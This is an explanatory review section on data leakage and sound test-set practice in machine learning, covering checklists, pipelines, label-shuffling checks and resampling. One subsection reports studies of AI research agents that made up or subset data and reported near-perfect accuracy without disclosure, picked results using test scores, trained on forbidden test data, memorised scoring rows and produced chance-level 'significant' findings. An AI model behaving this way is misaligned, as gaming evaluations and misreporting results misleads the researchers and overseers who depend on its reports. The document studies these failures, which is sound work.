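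### Errors that no detector sees

The script above would look the same if the hospital table had five rows per patient, so a program that analyses only the code could not detect that a random split was wrong. Yang et al. and Urban et al. both exclude this error from their programs' checks. They also exclude improper features, because recognising one requires knowing what the columns mean. Nor can a program determine whether a random split is wrong for records from different years without information about how the model will be used.

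These blind spots include some of the most damaging errors. Splitting EEG recordings by segment raised accuracy by 47 points in the Alzheimer's experiment, yet a detector would have passed that script if it had no other errors, and would have flagged a harmless rescaling step. A human auditor can find repeated patients, but needs the code and either the data or a good description of the data.

### AI agents that analyse data

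AI agents can now write and run an entire analysis, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several agent-written scripts combined the training and test data before scaling or filling in missing values, as Kaggle competitors often do. Most benchmarks for such agents do not publish the final scripts, so it is unclear how much this affects benchmark results. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes another agent, whose developers saw similar faults and added a step that checks each script for leakage.

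In *ML2B* (2025), static analysis flagged fewer than 10% of 2,520 agent submissions, and about 4% remained after the researchers removed false alarms. Roughly half the warnings were therefore wrong, so precision was far lower than that of Yang's program on notebooks. The 4% rate is probably lower than it would be in free-form work, because the benchmark made agents put training and prediction in separate functions.

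Luo and colleagues tested whether two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, used test labels in training. Both systems run experiments and write a paper about them. The systems had to classify strings of symbols by a hidden rule, which the researchers invented so that no language model could have seen it before. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

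Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory failed to separate training, validation and test data in 20 runs each. However, in four runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and so reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two runs. The resulting papers did not always disclose these changes, so a reader could have mistaken the scores for results on the original test set.

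Both systems also let test scores influence which results they reported. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, and asked it to pick one. They then swapped the test scores so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score and the bottom-ranked one had the best. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. Each percentage below comes from 200 trials.

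| System and choice | Original test scores | Swapped test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picks the best experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the worst experiment | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the best experiment | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the worst experiment | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is good evidence that the systems selected on test data, but it does not show how much their reported scores were inflated. Test scores rarely contradict validation scores so sharply in real experiments. The systems' designers are also partly at fault, because they could have hidden the test scores until the choice was final. Both systems used language models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

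Some newer tests give agents direct access to test scores. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test data, and another language model checks for violations. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that some agents trained on the test data anyway. It also notes that every agent receives a script that scores the model on the test set. An agent can therefore use the test scores to tune the model without breaking the rule against training on the test data.

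Agents differ in how they use such access. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two leading agents in the same unsupervised loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its solution general even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs, so an average rate of cheating across agents would describe neither of them.

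Reviewers who read only a polished paper can miss such problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined 117 papers written by three AI agents. The papers looked good to reviewers who saw only the manuscripts, but fell well short once reviewers also checked the code and results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that developers of such systems now release code more often than they release the records needed to verify a particular claim.

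The most recent evidence on choosing results after seeing them is about statistical tests, not predictive accuracy. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

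The prompt probably matters. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two agents with a prompt to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. With 20 runs per group, either increase could be due to chance. The study used real data and a fixed hypothesis, so the agents had less freedom than if they had been asked for any compelling finding.

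Unlike a human analyst, an agent can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a reported p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no effect. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They then calculate

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | its result is at least as strong) / P(agent chooses the analysis).

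By Bayes' rule, the p-value that accounts for the agent's choice of analysis is λ times the reported one. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks strong, λ is 2 and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%. It does not cover a researcher who dislikes the agent's answer and rewrites the prompt, because the researcher's decisions cannot be rerun.

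## Reporting rules, software and protocols meant to keep the sets apart

Most published studies come without code, so readers usually rely on the authors' description of how they handled the data. Several groups have written checklists to make those descriptions more complete. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, has 32 items for studies in any field. Three of the items cover leakage, and researchers who want more detail on it are referred to Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets.

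Medicine has separate checklists for reporting a study and for judging one. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), lists 27 items to report about a clinical prediction model. *PROBAST+AI*, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), gives reviewers 34 questions about a model's quality and risk of bias. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), updates a checklist first published in 2020.

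| Checklist | Who completes it | Key wording on the split |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Authors in any field | Justify that all steps "only use information from the training dataset" |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of clinical prediction studies | Describe "whether the data were partitioned, considering any sample size requirements" |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers of clinical prediction studies | "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?" |
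| CLAIM (2020 wording) | Authors of medical-imaging studies | "Level at which partitions are disjoint", such as image, patient or institution |

TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers report their work and does not prescribe how they do it. Its glossary rules out any overlap in participants between the training and evaluation data, but none of the 27 items mentions leakage. A team that used data from all its patients to select features before splitting the data could complete the checklist truthfully without revealing the error. This would be harder with REFORMS, which requires authors to give the exact sequence of transformations and identify those that depend on the data.

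Under REFORMS, authors also report the number of people, the number of rows, and the share of missing values for each outcome. Reporting missing values would have drawn attention to the gaps in the civil war test set.

PROBAST+AI includes this question for studies that use cross-validation: "were all model development steps replicated in the resampling process?" A reviewer would have to answer no if a team had selected genes before cross-validation. Another question addresses oversampling by checking whether the evaluation data kept their original class balance.

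### Do authors follow the checklists?

According to the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, only 12 of 118 eligible papers (10%) included a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned some adherence without proof. When reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were correct.

The gap may be wider in radiomics, where researchers make predictions from hundreds of measurements computed from medical images. Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* that only 7 of 117 papers included a checklist or quality score. Authors claimed 91% adherence to CLEAR, a radiomics checklist, but experts confirmed 66%. Pozzi and colleagues also give the average gap as 21 points, not the 25 implied by those figures, but authors overstated their adherence either way.

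*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) covers 45 of the most recent cancer studies published up to January 2025. Of these, 98% reported the results of internal validation, and the reviewers considered tuning and validation well documented. But 98% gave no details of a sample-size calculation and 93% gave none about access to their code, so readers could seldom check how a team had tested its model.

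The same reviewers used the 2019 version of PROBAST and rated the overall risk of bias as low in 89% of the studies. This figure is hard to reconcile with their other ratings. A low overall rating normally requires a low rating in all four domains, but the reviewers rated the risk from the choice and measurement of predictors as unclear in 29% of the studies, so at most 71% could have qualified.

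A study can also score well on a reporting checklist without testing its model rigorously. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, found that the studies met between 67.5% and 82.5% of the CLAIM items, but none had tested its model on outside data.

Reporting has improved over time in some fields. In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, half of the cancer-imaging studies documented two or fewer of the three sets, but documentation was better in later papers and in high-impact clinical journals. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, CLAIM scores rose by year across 325 studies, although the average for methods was only 19.8 out of 38. Pozzi and colleagues cite a steady rise in quality scores across 1,574 radiomics publications, with a median score of 31% of the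 maximum.

These trends are not evidence that the checklists worked, because none of the reviews compares authors who had to use a checklist with similar authors who did not. The review of cancer studies includes no earlier papers for comparison, and its latest papers appeared less than a year after TRIPOD+AI.

The appendix to *REFORMS* describes a review of educational research in which Peugh and Enders could detect missing data in 16% of studies from 1999 and 42% of studies from 2003. Between those years, a task force of the American Psychological Association recommended better reporting. The increase suggests that a recommendation can change what researchers disclose, but not that they handled their data better. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a common scoring system that may make a similar before-and-after comparison easier for clinical models.

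Poor reporting also limits what reviewers can do with the newer tools. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed gave no details of tuning or of safeguards against leakage. Its reviewers expected a full assessment with the new version to mostly measure underreporting.

### A protocol, step by step

A team can complete most of these items easily if it plans how to separate its data before exploring it. The steps below use the invented hospital study of 120 patients.

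1. State the claim. The team writes down whom the model is for and what doctors will know when they use it. A model for new patients at this hospital needs a different test from a model for any hospital. The team also removes measurements that doctors would take only after making the diagnosis.

2. Choose the unit of splitting. This is the patient if the claim is about new patients, the hospital if it is about new hospitals, and a period of time if it is about the future. The team also looks for duplicate records, which may have different patient numbers.

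3. Split first. The team assigns the patients to sets, saves the list and puts the test data away. It does this before it plots the data, fills any gaps or selects any features.

4. Fit every step on the training data only. The REFORMS guidance recommends filling gaps with means "within each of the folds", which a reader could wrongly take to mean calculating a new mean from the test fold. The team may oversample the training patients, but Isaksen and colleagues insist that nobody should rebalance the test set.

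5. Tune in an inner loop. The team compares settings by cross-validation on the patients outside the test set, which avoids what Isaksen and colleagues call an "unlucky split". The choice of algorithm, features and decision threshold belongs in this loop too.

6. Score once. The team fixes the model, the threshold and the measure of performance, then runs the model on the test patients and reports the score with a confidence interval. If it later changes the model because of that score, it needs new test data.

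7. Report what was tried. This includes abandoned models and outcome definitions, because readers cannot judge how much luck helped the winner without knowing how many competitors it had. The *REFORMS* appendix cites a check of 50 papers from a language-processing conference. About 74% of them gave some information about the best settings, but at most 10% gave specific details of the search.

A team can make its plan more credible by registering it in advance. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have results. Pozzi and colleagues cite research, mostly from psychology, in which 44% of Registered Reports had positive findings, compared with 96% of standard papers. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier hypotheses.

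### Pipelines and packages

Software can keep pre-processing and tuning inside the training data. A pipeline object bundles the model with every step that learns from the data, so cross-validation refits them all in each round. The following Python script applies a pipeline from the imbalanced-learn library to the hospital data.

```
1  X_dev, X_test, y_dev, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, stratify=y)
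2  steps = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), SMOTE(), LogisticRegression())
3  search = GridSearchCV(steps, {"logisticregression__C": [0.1, 1, 10]})
4  search.fit(X_dev, y_dev)
5  search.score(X_test, y_test)
```

Line 1 sets aside 30 patients for testing, five of them sick. Line 4 compares three settings of the logistic regression by five-fold cross-validation on the other 90. In each round, the code calculates the means and creates the artificial patients from that round's 72 training patients alone. It rescales the 18 held-out patients with those means but does not oversample them. Line 5 treats the test patients the same way.

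A pipeline does not prevent errors made outside it. If each patient had several rows, line 1 would still split the rows at random. The team could also have selected its measurements before line 1, or could rerun line 5 after every change.

Korkmaz points out that widely used R frameworks such as caret, tidymodels and mlr3 rely on the analyst to specify which rows belong together. In bioLeak, Korkmaz's own package, the analyst has to choose a type of split at the start. The split can keep all rows from the same person, laboratory batch or study in one fold, or it can follow time order with a gap between the training and test periods. The package then fits the pre-processing on the training folds, supports nested tuning and checks for near-duplicates. The analyst still has to identify the right column for the split.

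Korkmaz used the package to separate the causes of a high score in ovarian cancer data from 14 studies, which had 2,015 samples in total. The models predicted three-year survival from gene activity. Each row of the table differs from the row above in one way.

| Analysis | AUC |
|---|---|
| One study held out at a time, 100 genes selected in each round | 0.610 |
| All 2,000 genes available to the model | 0.682 |
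| Rows split at random instead of by study | 0.717 |
| Three leaky features added | 0.810 |

The first 0.072 of the 0.200 gap is a legitimate improvement from letting the model use more genes. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would attribute the whole gap to leakage.

Even with whole studies held out, the duplicate search found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between the training and test data. Korkmaz argues that these pairs did not inflate the score, because holding out a study keeps its replicates together. That cannot be the reason, since each of these pairs comes from two different studies. The pairs may exist because some patients are in more than one study, or the similarity threshold may be too loose to pick out real copies.

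### Shuffling the labels as a check

A team can extend the shuffled-label test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues to its whole procedure by rerunning every step, including feature selection and tuning, on each set of shuffled labels. If the AUC averages clearly above 0.5 over many shuffles, the procedure inflates scores. Selecting genes using all the samples would fail this check, and so would reporting the best of many tuning scores. As in the original test, all of a person's rows must share one shuffled label.

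A quicker version of the test keeps the model's original predictions and compares them with shuffled labels. This only tests whether the predictions are better than chance, which a sound model's predictions should be too. In Korkmaz's simulations, the quick version gave a significant result for 84% of the clean datasets that contained a real signal. Among datasets with no signal, it gave a significant result for about 8% of the clean ones and 85% to 100% of those with a leaky feature based on each person's average outcome. Researchers with real data do not know whether there is a signal, so they cannot tell from a significant result whether they have found leakage or a real pattern.

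Even the full version of the check misses errors made before the shuffle. In the civil war data, missing values had already been filled in using the real outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes in the completed file would break their link with the filled-in values, and the AUC would fall to about 0.5, as it would without a leak. An improper feature, such as a drug used to treat the disease being predicted, would pass the check for the same reason, as would a measurement taken after the time of prediction. The computer also cannot repeat decisions that a researcher made by hand after seeing earlier scores.

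### Letting someone else hold the test data

A team that has its own test labels can always reuse them. Other people can prevent this by holding the data, but each such arrangement still allows some errors.

| Arrangement | How it works | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Locked test set | Someone outside the team keeps the test cases and scores the final model once | A wrong unit of splitting, improper features, steps done before the split |
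| Evaluation server | Teams submit predictions or code and receive a score | Tuning through repeated submissions, improper features |
| External validation | Researchers test the finished model on data collected elsewhere | Patients who are in both datasets, improper features recorded in both places |

An evaluation server protects the test set better if teams submit code, as in the blind autism contest, because the organisers can then hide the test features as well as the labels. Organisers can also limit the number of submissions or withhold the final scores, so teams learn less about the test set.

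Of the three arrangements, only external validation tests whether a model works in a new place. Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of deep learning in radiology in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on external data, with a median drop in AUC of 0.046. New scanners and patients may explain part of the drop.

Researchers can also undo the protection that new data provide by adjusting the model to them. Pozzi and colleagues describe a model for predicting where head-and-neck cancers will recur, whose balanced accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70% in an independent group of patients. Recalibrating the decision threshold raised it to 78%. If the researchers chose the new threshold using those same patients, the 78% is a tuned score and needs to be confirmed on another group.

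Most teams skip external validation. Only 14% of the 1,574 radiomics publications reported it. The *REFORMS* appendix cites a review of 152 clinical studies, 86 of which recommended using their model in practice. Of those 86 articles, 74 included no external validation.

### One fixed split or repeated resampling

Ewout Steyerberg, Gary Collins and other statisticians who work on clinical prediction object to holding back a random part of a small dataset for testing, because it leaves fewer patients for building the model and the test score depends heavily on which patients end up in the test set. They prefer to build the model on all the patients, estimate its performance by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data, and then validate it externally.

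If a model in the hospital study classifies 85% of patients correctly, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 13 percentage points with a test set of 30. Cross-validation on all 120 patients would reduce the margin to roughly six points, or somewhat more because the folds share training data. A margin of three points requires about 540 test patients.

Many medical studies have too few patients even before the data are split. Pozzi and colleagues cite an analysis of 116 radiomics studies with a median training set of 150 patients. Only 12 of the studies met all the criteria for an adequate sample, and the median shortfall was 268 patients.

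One common form of resampling is the bootstrap. The team first fits a model to all n patients and records its score on them, S. It then draws n patients at random with replacement, repeats the whole procedure on this sample, and scores the resulting model on both the sample and the original patients. After B repeats, the corrected score is

S − (1/B) Σ (score on sample b − score on original patients).

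If S is 0.90 and the repeated models average 0.91 on their own samples and 0.83 on the original patients, the corrected score is 0.82.

This correction is too small for models that memorise their training data, because each sample contains about 63% of the original patients. Suppose the features are pure noise, the two classes are equally common, and a model copies the label of the most similar training patient. The model will be right about everyone in its sample and half of the others, or about 82% of the original patients. The corrected accuracy will therefore also be about 82%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Cross-validation is safer for such models because it scores them only on held-out patients.

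The statisticians who favor resampling are right when the dataset is small and a computer can repeat every decision that went into the model. Resampling then gives a more stable estimate and leaves all the patients available for the final model.

A fixed test set is better than resampling when researchers make decisions that no script can repeat, such as redefining the outcome after looking at a plot. The score on a locked test set reflects the effect of those decisions, which a resampled score does not capture. A fixed split is also practical when data are plentiful. With 100,000 patients, a team can hold back 10,000, measure accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and avoid training a large neural network hundreds of times.

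Resampling patients from one hospital shows only how the model would do on similar patients, so the argument for resampling depends on also doing external validation, which most teams leave out. A team with data from several hospitals can do part of that validation itself by holding out each hospital in turn, then fitting the final model to data from all of them.
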